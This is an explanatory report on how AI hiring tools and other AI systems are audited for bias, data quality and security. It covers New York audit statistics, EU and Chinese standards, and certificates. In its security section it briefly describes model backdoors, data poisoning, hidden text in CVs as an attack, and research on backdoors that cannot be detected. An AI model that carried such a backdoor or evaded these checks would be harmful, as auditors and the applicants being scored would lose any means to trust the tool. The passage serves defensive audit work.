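Even when the data is split into only four groups, the ratios are imprecise. The Black women's ratio of 0.5 looks like an enormous disparity, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.81, which just includes a passing ratio. The "culture fit" example in *Bias Audit*, from the Rules of the City of New York, includes four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the men and two of the women score above the median. That difference of one person gives the men an impact ratio of 1.00 and the women 0.67.

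Small groups also distort the figures for other groups, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The 168 applicants in that example average 12 per combined group. If a tool tossed a coin for each member of 14 groups of 12, at least one group would have nine or more successes about two times in three. A group with the expected six successes would then have a ratio of 0.67 or less only because another group was lucky. Six of the 14 groups in the city's example have a ratio of exactly 0.67.

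Testing for significance helps, but comparing 13 groups with the highest one creates 13 chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, an unbiased tool would show at least one "significant" difference about half the time. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, but this makes a real disparity against a small group even harder to detect.

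New York's 2% rule lets auditors leave out small groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this excludes people the law is supposed to protect. By their census figures, six of the 14 groups that combine race and sex each make up less than 2% of the city's population. People of two or more races make up about 3.4%, so they would stay in the comparison by race, but the men and women in this group would each fall below 2% if counted separately.

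The 2% rule is also wrong to go by a group's share of the sample, because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group. The four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the city's example, so the auditor must publish a nearly meaningless ratio for them. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough people for a fairly precise ratio.

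## How do auditors check the quality of data?

An audit depends on both the data developers used to train the system and the data the auditor uses to test it. Poor training data can make a system treat people unfairly, but a good audit may still reveal this. Flaws in the auditor's data are harder to notice because they make the audit's findings unreliable.

The tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.8. If an employee tidying the records before the audit deletes 20 incomplete applications, all from women the tool had rejected, the auditor sees 40 of 80 women advance. The impact ratio rises to 1.0, although the tool has not changed.

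The main international standard for checking data is the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers 23 characteristics, such as accuracy, completeness, balance and timeliness. An organisation can measure them in training data, test data or the data a system handles in use. Under the standard, each organisation chooses which characteristics matter and sets its own acceptance criteria, so a claim to follow it means little unless the organisation also publishes those criteria.

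European standards bodies adopted this part in 2025, but the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), doesn't link it to any European directive or regulation. A company that follows it therefore doesn't seem to gain the presumption that it meets Article 10, the AI Act's rule on data. The certification company SGS sells certificates for the third part of the series, which sets requirements for managing data quality. These certificates cover a company's procedures, so a certified company can still have a bad dataset.

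### Origin, permission and completeness

To check origin and permission, an auditor picks records at random and traces each one to a licence, a contract or a person's consent. The usual measure is the share of records with valid paperwork. Under China's unusually specific standard for generative AI, in CSET's translation, the assessor draws at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and looks for collection records, then takes 100 of these and checks whether anyone had forbidden their collection. One bad item is enough to fail. A companion standard makes tracing easier by requiring source information on every data sample, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*.

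The check does not detect faults in the data's content. For example, an employer may have the right to use its hiring decisions from the past 20 years, even if its managers were prejudiced throughout that period.

To measure completeness, the auditor counts the empty fields, preferably for each group separately, and reports the share of fields that are filled in. This wouldn't reveal that the 20 women's records were deleted, because a deleted record leaves no empty fields to count. To detect the deletion, the auditor would have to compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

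Records can also be incomplete because the auditor looks too early. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined health data in which patients' race was often recorded late. In one case, an early analysis of a blood sugar test underestimated a rate among Hispanic patients by 5.56 percentage points. The errors varied in size and direction, so an auditor couldn't apply a standard correction.

### Labels, groups and proxies

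A label is the answer that a system learns to predict, such as "good employee". The auditor can ask two people to label a random sample again without seeing the original labels, and measure how often the new labels match the originals. Labels that match can still be biased, because the new labellers may share the original labellers' prejudices or the label itself may be a poor choice. If the label is "promoted within two years" and the company was slow to promote women, the system will learn to prefer men even if every label is correct.

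To check coverage, the auditor measures the difference between each group's share of the data and its share of the people the company will use the system on. Because this measure covers only overall shares, a dataset can pass even if all the women in it worked in one department.

Wrong labels may do more damage than poor coverage, which gets a lot of attention in the law and in public debate. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted the training data for models on seven datasets, then tested the models on unaltered data. On census income data, the model's true positive rate was initially 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers changed 20% of the women's "high income" labels to "low income", and to 55 points when they changed all of them.

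Removing people from the training data had much less effect. In each of the researchers' eight comparisons, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by three points or less. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two comparisons, and in one the gap narrowed. In six of the eight, leaving the group out entirely produced a smaller gap than including it with 20% of its favourable labels wrong, although most of these differences could be noise.

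A provider that treats Article 10 mainly as a demand for representative data could add thousands of badly labelled records and make its system less fair. However, Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, and those may be biased too. Coverage probably matters more for a speech recogniser whose training data lacks a particular accent. The audit data always needs enough members of each group for the auditor to measure how the system treats them.

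A proxy is a variable that can stand in for a protected characteristic, such as a women's college on a CV for sex. To test for proxies, auditors train a second model to predict the characteristic from everything else in the data. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that this model gives a higher score to a random member of the group than to a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ceccon and colleagues got 0.93 for sex in the income data and 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data. Wrong labels generally did the most harm where the proxies were strong, presumably because a model can reproduce prejudice against women only if something in the data distinguishes them from men.

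A high AUC doesn't show that the system uses the proxies, or that using them would be wrong. A truck driver's licence may predict sex quite well and still be a fair requirement.

### Changes since the data was collected

Auditors compare older data with recent data, for example by measuring how much the average age or the share of each occupation has changed. This can miss a change in what the data means. The share of applicants with a career gap could be the same in two different years, even if most of the gaps were due to pandemic job losses in the first year but not in the second.

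New York's rules don't limit how old audit data can be or where it can come from. Based on the population figures in some published audits, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants weren't from New York. They recommend using only hiring data from the past 12 months that is relevant to the city.

A company that finds faults in its data still has to fix them. In one example from *AIReg-Bench* (2025), two evaluations, one of them by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave a system's documents a 3 against Article 10, meaning a moderate probability of compliance. The documents carefully described gaps and biases in the data, but the company had done little about them beyond warning its customers.

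### What a sample can prove

Nobody can read a billion training records, so auditors check samples. In the Chinese standard's manual check of 4,000 items, at most 4% may be faulty. Suppose the assessor finds exactly 160 faulty items, which is 4%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3.4% to 4.6%. The sample passes, but it doesn't show that the dataset is within the limit. For 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of all items are faulty, the assessor would have to find no more than about 139 faulty ones. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference to this, as long as the sample is random and the dataset is much larger than the sample.

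The same sample is nearly useless for small groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data, the sample will contain about four of its records. Even if all four were faulty, the overall fault rate would rise by only 0.1 points. If half of the group's records were wrong, about one sample in seven would contain none of the wrong ones. Auditors can address this by sampling the group separately. With 400 of its records and the same 4% fault rate, the margin of error would be about 2 points.

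A perfect score can also be misleading. Suppose a chatbot answers 50 questions designed to provoke age discrimination and none of its answers is discriminatory. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 50, so the auditor can't rule out a rate of nearly 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a rough estimate of this upper limit. Under the Chinese standard, the assessor may ask only about 25 questions of this kind, and a perfect score on those can't rule out a failure rate of 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 questions without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to questions like those in the bank, and users may ask very different ones.

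Because the 90% pass mark for answers pools all 31 risks, a model can fail several categories completely and still pass overall. With the smallest permitted question bank and 50 questions on each of the nine kinds of discrimination, a model that failed every question on three kinds and passed everything else would score about 92.5% and pass. If it failed every question on all nine kinds, it would score about 77.5% and fail.

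But a company may write a larger bank. If it has 10,000 questions and the same 450 are about discrimination, the model that fails all nine kinds would score about 95.5%, so the larger bank makes the test much easier to pass. The model would fail the standard's separate test of refusals only if it also answered too many of the questions it should refuse.

A pass mark for each category would close this gap, but it would also require more questions, because a score of 90% on 50 questions per category has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

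### When applicants' sex or race is unknown

Most published audits in New York lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To see how much this can matter, suppose 1,000 people apply for a job:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Women | 400 | 176 | 44% |
| Sex unknown | 200 | 80 | 40% |

The auditor leaves out the last row and reports an impact ratio of 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. In the worst case for women, all 80 selected people of unknown sex are men and all 120 rejected ones are women. Men's selection rate is then 280 of 480, or 58.3%, and women's is 176 of 520, or 33.8%, which gives a ratio of 0.58. If instead the 80 selected people are women and the 120 rejected ones are men, women have the higher rate and the men's ratio is 0.72.

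Unlike a margin of error, these bounds would not narrow with ten times as many applicants if the share of unknowns stayed the same.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler formula for New York's published audits. For the lower bound, it counts everyone of unknown sex as an unselected member of one group and leaves the other groups' rates unchanged. Here that gives 176 / 600 = 29.3% for women and a ratio of 0.59, close to the true worst case. Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the lower bounds were below 0.8. When the researchers instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

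Because the worst case is extreme, an auditor can also work out what would make the tool fail the four-fifths rule. If half of the 200 unknown applicants are women, the ratio drops below 0.8 only if the tool selected at least 54 of the 100 men and at most 26 of the 100 women. That gap would be far larger than the one among applicants who stated their sex. An auditor could reasonably call this unlikely, although people who decline to state their sex may differ from those who do.

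New York requires employers to publish how many people are in the unknown category but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing both, which can narrow the bounds. Auditors can sometimes narrow them further with a second dataset. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a method that combines incomplete datasets, finds every overall pattern consistent with all of them, and reports the resulting range of fairness measures.

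Rerunning an audit can change its conclusion more often than missing data does. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran simulated audits on American census data in which the auditor compared several ways of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed and sample of records changed it in 53.8%. Tomar always used complete labels to measure the results, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor can measure a gap between groups without them. Its findings suggest that auditors should report how much their conclusions change when they rerun the audit.

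### Guessing who belongs to which group

The obvious remedy is to ask applicants, but they may refuse, and privacy law limits what companies can collect. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) notes that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only personal data that is relevant to their purpose. The AI Act has an exception that allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as "strictly necessary" and with safeguards, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The Act also mentions technology that brings the algorithm to the data, so an auditor could run the calculation on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

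American researchers and regulators often infer race instead. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified form is

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

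Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a white American is three times as likely as a Black American to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 / 1.8, or 33%. The rule assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. A later version also uses first names.

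The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, published an assessment of its own use of BISG in 2014, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). The method is good enough to be tempting. *STRATA* (2025) puts its error rate on Florida voter records at 15.1%, but the errors aren't random:

- BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.
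- The standard version makes only a generic guess for surnames missing from the census list, as *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains.
- A woman who took her husband's surname may be assigned his race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias depends on how common such surnames are, how much they mislead the method, and how much the outcomes of these women differ from those of other women of their race.

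Mislabelling people's race can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.8. If 20% of the people labelled Black are actually white, and 10% of those labelled white are actually Black, the auditor will see rates of 49% and 42%, a ratio of 0.86. This assumes that mislabelled people fare the same as others of their race. If the Black applicants labelled white are richer and do better than other Black applicants, the gap between the labelled groups could instead look too large.

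Instead of assigning the applicant in the example a single race, auditors can count them as one third Black and two thirds white. But *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that this also gives a biased estimate of the gap between groups if decisions still depend on race after accounting for the other information about a person. That is the kind of discrimination auditors are looking for. A large gap estimated from inferred race can be a reason to investigate, but failing to find one this way is weak evidence that there is no gap.

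New York City doesn't allow bias audits to use inferred data on sex or race, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of official answers to common questions. The rule is less clear in practice. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) covers a tool that flags suspected cheating in coding tests. HackerRank had no self-reported data, so it inferred sex and race from names with free software, citing its data protection contract with customers. BABL AI, the auditor, noted that the result would probably count as "test data" under the city's rules and passed the system.

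The published summary also contains inconsistent figures. It lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, but only 1,070 Black applicants in total. The figures for white and Asian applicants appear to be swapped between two tables. A reader can find both problems by adding up the rows.

### Test data or real decisions

Historical data is useful because it records what happened to real applicants. But New York lets employers pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs, and pooling can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a large employer's tool selects half of 5,000 men and half of 5,000 women. A small employer uses the same tool with a different cut-off and selects 30 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women. Women's selection rate is 0.5 times men's at the small employer but 0.99 times men's in the pooled data, and both employers can publish the pooled figure.

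Test data can be much worse than historical records. Auditors in New York City may use it when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined that term. Its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so with enough invented applicants the ratios between groups will be close to 1.0 however biased the real tool is.

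Auditors still have good reasons to use test data. A new tool has no historical data, and an audit shouldn't have to wait until the tool has rejected thousands of people. Paired tests also depend on test data. An auditor can also include enough members of a small group to get a precise result, much as pymetrics did when it tested its models on equal numbers of people from each group who had already played its games.

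In all these cases, the auditor should run realistic applications through the same version of the tool that the employer will use, with the same cut-off, and explain how they chose the applications. The results show only how the tool treats those applications. The employer's own applicants may have different qualifications, so the auditor should repeat the test on real decisions once enough people have applied.

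## How do auditors test security, and what can a passed test show?

A security audit of a CV scorer covers the computer system that holds the applications and the model that scores them. Auditors test for attacks on the system, such as a login with a stolen password, separately from attacks on the model, such as hidden text in a CV, because a company can be well protected against one kind and vulnerable to the other. Recital 76 of the AI Act lists attacks on training data and models alongside attacks on the infrastructure they run on.

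### The computer system around the model

Auditors usually begin with documents and logs. They might compare the list of people who can open the application records with the current staff list to find mismatches, such as four accounts that belong to people who have left. They might then search the access logs for unusually large downloads. Logs can be incomplete, so auditors also check which events the system records and who could delete the entries.

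A vulnerability scanner compares the company's software and settings with a catalogue of known faults and lists the matches, usually by severity. The security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, open-source software that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026). Scans are good at finding such mistakes. But the Wiz researchers also found flaws in LiteLLM's code, and a scanner can't list a flaw like that until somebody has discovered it.

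In a penetration test, the company invites specialists to try to break into its systems. A written agreement sets out which systems they may test and for how long. Their report describes how far they got and which weaknesses they found. If two testers fail to reach the applicants' records in a week, the test shows only that those two could not do it in that time and within the agreed limits.

Auditors also check where components came from, because most AI systems contain software, data or models made by others. They ask for an inventory of these components and compare each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one its maker published. If the codes match, nobody has altered the file since the maker published it. The evidence is a list of components with their sources, versions and any mismatches.

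### The model itself

| Threat | What the test checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | Whether small changes to an input alter the result | Share of test cases in which the model stays right |
| Tampered training data | Who could change the data, and whether any records look out of place | Change records and a list of suspicious items |
| Hidden behaviour | Whether the model acts abnormally on particular inputs | Abnormal behaviour found, with the methods and access used |
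| Leakage of training data | Whether outputs reveal that someone's record was in the training data, or repeat its contents | How often testers identified or recovered a record |

Robustness measurement, which tests a tool against manipulated inputs, gives the clearest numbers. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 scanned driving licences and judges 950 correctly. Testers then make small changes to each scan that a person wouldn't notice, and the tool still judges 700 correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, but its robust accuracy against those changes is 70%.

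Even models trained to resist such changes have trouble. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) puts the best tested result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, at 74%. It cites an estimate that progress would level off at about 90%, and that getting there would take roughly a billion times as much computing as the current best model used.

A leakage test can also produce a simple number. Testers take 100 CVs, half of them from the training data, and use the model's outputs to try to tell whether each CV was in that data. If they are right about 50 times, they did no better than guessing. If they are right 80 times, the outputs are revealing information about the people whose CVs were used in training.

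A system can produce wrong outputs for reasons unrelated to security. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes from natural ones, such as a difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use. For example, a CV-scoring tool's results could become erratic without any attack if applicants switch to a new CV format. An auditor would need to test the tool on ordinary disturbances, such as new layouts and blurred scans, as well as on deliberate manipulation.

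### What the Chinese and European rules ask for

China's standard for generative AI, in the CSET translation, requires providers to regularly audit the security of their development framework, code and other components, and to regularly inspect the model for backdoors. It doesn't define "regularly". A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's normal behavior when an input meets a secret condition. Providers must also monitor inputs for attacks and separate the environment in which they train the model from the one in which it answers users. They can do this with different machines or, for example, with separate virtual networks.

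For components and backdoors, the assessor mostly checks paperwork. The method requires rules, technical plans and records showing that the provider did the audits and inspections, but it doesn't require the assessor to search the model for a backdoor. A company could run a poor search every month, file the results and still pass. The assessor does test directly for forbidden content.

The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of security, which is a goal rather than a list of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers should tailor technical solutions to the system's risks and context. A border-control system might therefore need stronger protection than a tool that sorts applications for a summer job.

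The European standards organisations published a draft standard, prEN 18282, in May 2026 to make this goal more concrete, and took comments on it until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN. Its clauses cover tests for poisoned data, manipulated inputs and leaks of confidential information, as well as red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. The draft also covers when to test, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and what counts as acceptable. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use a different measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

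The draft covers only threats specific to AI and leaves networks, servers and passwords to conventional cybersecurity standards. A provider could follow all of it and still protect applicants' records with only a default password.

Assessors can apply the Chinese rules consistently because they check whether records exist, but this tells them little about the quality of the work. The European approach focuses on the result, but in most cases the provider decides what is appropriate and then assesses itself. Neither the Chinese standard nor the AI Act sets a minimum score for resistance to manipulated inputs.

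### Certificates for management systems

Some companies cite a certificate for their management system, meaning their rules, responsibilities and procedures. The international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001. According to DQS, which issues these certificates, an accredited body audits the management system in two stages, then checks it periodically to keep the certificate valid.

Such an audit lets outsiders see how a company handles risk, which Europe's internal control procedure does not. The auditor can find out whether anyone is responsible for security and whether staff assess risks before a release and follow up on incidents. But the certificate doesn't show how a particular model responds to a manipulated input. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which focuses on an organisation's practices and processes, from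 the AI Act, which targets individual systems and product safety.

Certificates for general information security have the same limit. LiteLLM's website described the company as certified under ISO 27001, the management standard for information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, an accountant's report on how well a service provider's controls worked over a period. In March 2026 the company suffered a malware incident, TechInformed reported. Neither certificate guarantees that every attack will fail, so the incident alone doesn't prove that the certificates were wrong, but it shows why customers shouldn't treat them as a guarantee.

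### Why a pass is weaker than it looks

Counting failures in a random sample shows roughly how often a model will fail for ordinary users, whose questions resemble the test, but not for attackers, who search for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a billion. An auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 0.001% chance of finding a failure and would correctly report that the failure rate is very probably below 0.03%, but an attacker who knows an input that causes the failure can succeed every time.

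Better tests search for weak points instead of drawing inputs at random, but they can miss those their search method is bad at finding. Brau and colleagues report that developers often propose a defence and show that it works against known attacks, and then someone weakens it with a stronger or merely better-tuned attack. A model that passed last year can therefore fail this year even if nobody has changed it.

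Attackers can also learn from published fixes, which reveal where the flaws were. LiteLLM (2026) warned that attackers with AI agents may be able to use this information before customers have time to upgrade. The company now plans to give early access to fixes for its most severe flaws through a private channel.

A passed test also covers only the version tested, and every update creates a new one. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a compromised version. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the incident to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. An auditor could have justifiably passed the previous version on 20 October, but a customer who installed the update the next day would have been running software the auditor had not tested. An auditor who had looked for exposed keys might have found the master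 key months earlier.

China's standard requires a new assessment after an important update, but it is unclear whether a new version of a single outside component, such as the compromised LiteLLM release, would count.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain kinds of hidden tampering with a model.

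*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is somewhat reassuring about a narrower case, in which the model learns the hidden rule only from the labels in its training data. If a training procedure can teach a model the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

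However, the defender needs full access to the model and examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. An auditor who has such examples already knows that something is wrong. The result is therefore more useful for investigating a suspected backdoor than for showing that a model nobody suspects is clean, and it doesn't cover changes made in other ways.

### What certification can still offer

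The draft standard prEN 18282 acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all security risks, and it does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. It calls for protection in proportion to the risk. On this view, a certificate can be valuable without proving that a system is secure, as long as it is based on more than a test of the finished model.

A company can make tampering harder by controlling how people build the system. It can limit who may change the training data, require a second person to approve each change, and keep a record that neither person can edit. These controls help even when no test could detect the result of tampering, and an auditor can verify them. I would trust a model with such a history more than one of unknown origin that had passed the same tests.

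Checking who published a piece of software can also fail to reveal that it has been compromised. The compromised version of LiteLLM came from the official source, so a customer who checked only the publisher would have found nothing wrong.

Mathematical guarantees go further than tests because they cover every possible change within a stated range, including changes nobody has tried. One method is to build the model so that its scores can't change faster than a known rate, called the Lipschitz constant. For an image classifier, Brau and colleagues give a formula for the range within which the answer is certain to stay the same:

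guaranteed range = (highest score − second-highest score) / (Lipschitz constant × √2)

Suppose the constant is 1 and the model gives "valid licence" a score of 0.8 and "invalid licence" 0.3. The range is 0.5 / 1.41, or about 0.35, so no change to the image smaller than that can turn "valid" into "invalid". To measure a change, you square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

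Without a known constant, a large lead for the highest score doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same when the input changes slightly. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network scored its answer 10.2 above the next one, but a change of about 0.07 to the image eliminated that lead. For the same image, a network built with a known constant was guaranteed to keep its answer under any change smaller than about 0.24.

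Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report some of the best results so far. ImageNet, the harder of their two tests here, consists of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Test images | Guaranteed range | Correct answers | Correct answers with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (about 0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

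These guarantees are real, but they cover small ranges. Colour values normally have 255 steps, and a range of 36/255 covers a change of 36 steps to a single value in a CIFAR-10 image, or about two thirds of a step to each of its 3,072 values. A sticker on the photographed object would usually change the image far more than that. Widening the range also lowers accuracy. The ImageNet model trained for a range of 1 gets 41.0% of the unaltered photographs right, compared with 57.0% for the model trained for the smaller range.

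A guarantee also shows only that an answer is stable. If the model wrongly accepts a forged licence, the guarantee means the model will still accept it after small changes. The last column therefore counts only correct answers.

Such guarantees are much less developed for tools that read CVs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, with guarantees comparable to those for image models. Researchers have certified some other text models against a limited number of edits to the input. But a small edit can change a text's meaning enough that the score should change, as when "licensed" becomes "unlicensed" in a truck driver's CV.

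The program that calculates a guarantee can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable errors in one widely cited program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although manipulated images within the supposedly safe range changed the model's answers. An auditor who relies on a mathematical guarantee therefore has to check both the theorem and the software that applies it.

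## What have the audits done so far found?

New York City has the most extensive public record because Local Law 144 makes employers publish their audit results. By November 2024, researchers had found 116 published audits of hiring tools there. Just over half of the audits report at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But too few employers have published audits for these results to show how hiring tools in the city usually treat applicants.

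### The search for audits

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so researchers have to search employers' websites one at a time. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might, but did not apply for any jobs.

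After checking the students' finds, the researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These employers were not typical of the city. Most had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top providers of internships, and the researchers also added employers they already knew had published an audit. Adding them should have raised the share with audits, but it was still only 5%.

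The researchers warn against concluding that the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool at all, or may give the tool's score no more weight than the interview, in which case the law doesn't apply. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it has decided not to publish. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

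The researchers also wrote to employers to ask about audits the search might have missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had not found. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had affected its hiring without producing an audit.

The students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and job seekers are unlikely to do better. Employers had put the documents in website footers, in careers FAQs, and among privacy notices and diversity reports. Fewer than a third of the documents that the students thought might be audits were audits. One employer published an audit with a long statement that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

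### What 116 audits report

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditing companies' websites. When they found one audit on an auditor's website, they looked there for others. They had to save copies because employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before they had finished checking their data from it, so they left it out.

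The researchers ended up with 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors, prepared by 11 auditors. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and the researchers counted each tool or job as a separate audit, for a total of 116. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software makes or shapes decisions in a way that the law covers.

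In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which groups did best or worst.

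The 53% and the earlier study's 2.3% (nine of 386 ratios below 0.8) can both be true, because the first counts audits with at least one low ratio and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, an average of about 30 each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one. This is only a rough check, since real ratios aren't independent.

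This is also a reason for caution about both headlines. A single low ratio among 30 may be due to chance, particularly if the group is small, but a low ratio for Black applicants matters even if the other 29 ratios are fine. To find out whether a tool disadvantages a particular group, readers have to look up that group's numbers.

Those numbers are often missing. In the reports Wright and colleagues read, employers had used the 2% rule to omit a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. An audit of a tool used by the property company Lendlease gave no ratios by race.

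Missing information about applicants is even more common. In 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues found, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Depending on how the researchers accounted for the unknown applicants, 28% or 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Both figures show how much the missing data could change the results, but neither is an estimate of how many tools fail.

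### Errors and odd results in the audits

In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should never happen because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, if a tool selects 60% of a tiny group, 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an auditor who ignores the tiny group gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.9, while an auditor who includes it gives them 0.75. The same hiring record can therefore pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on which groups the auditor includes.

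Many reports also lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, though the law requires employers to publish that date. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for. In a few, they couldn't find the auditor's name.

About three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, the researchers could not tell which. One set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. That is possible, but readers would need to know how the auditor built the data before finding the result reassuring.

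The airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seem to contain numbers from the same calculations. The law allows this to some extent, since employers may pool their records. But a job seeker who reads Pfizer's audit would probably assume that it describes applicants to Pfizer, and usually can't find out how many of them it includes.

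The requirement to repeat audits every year has also had mixed results. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, and some new audits may not have been due when the search ended. Even among the 13, some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they would not show how the tools performed over the past year.

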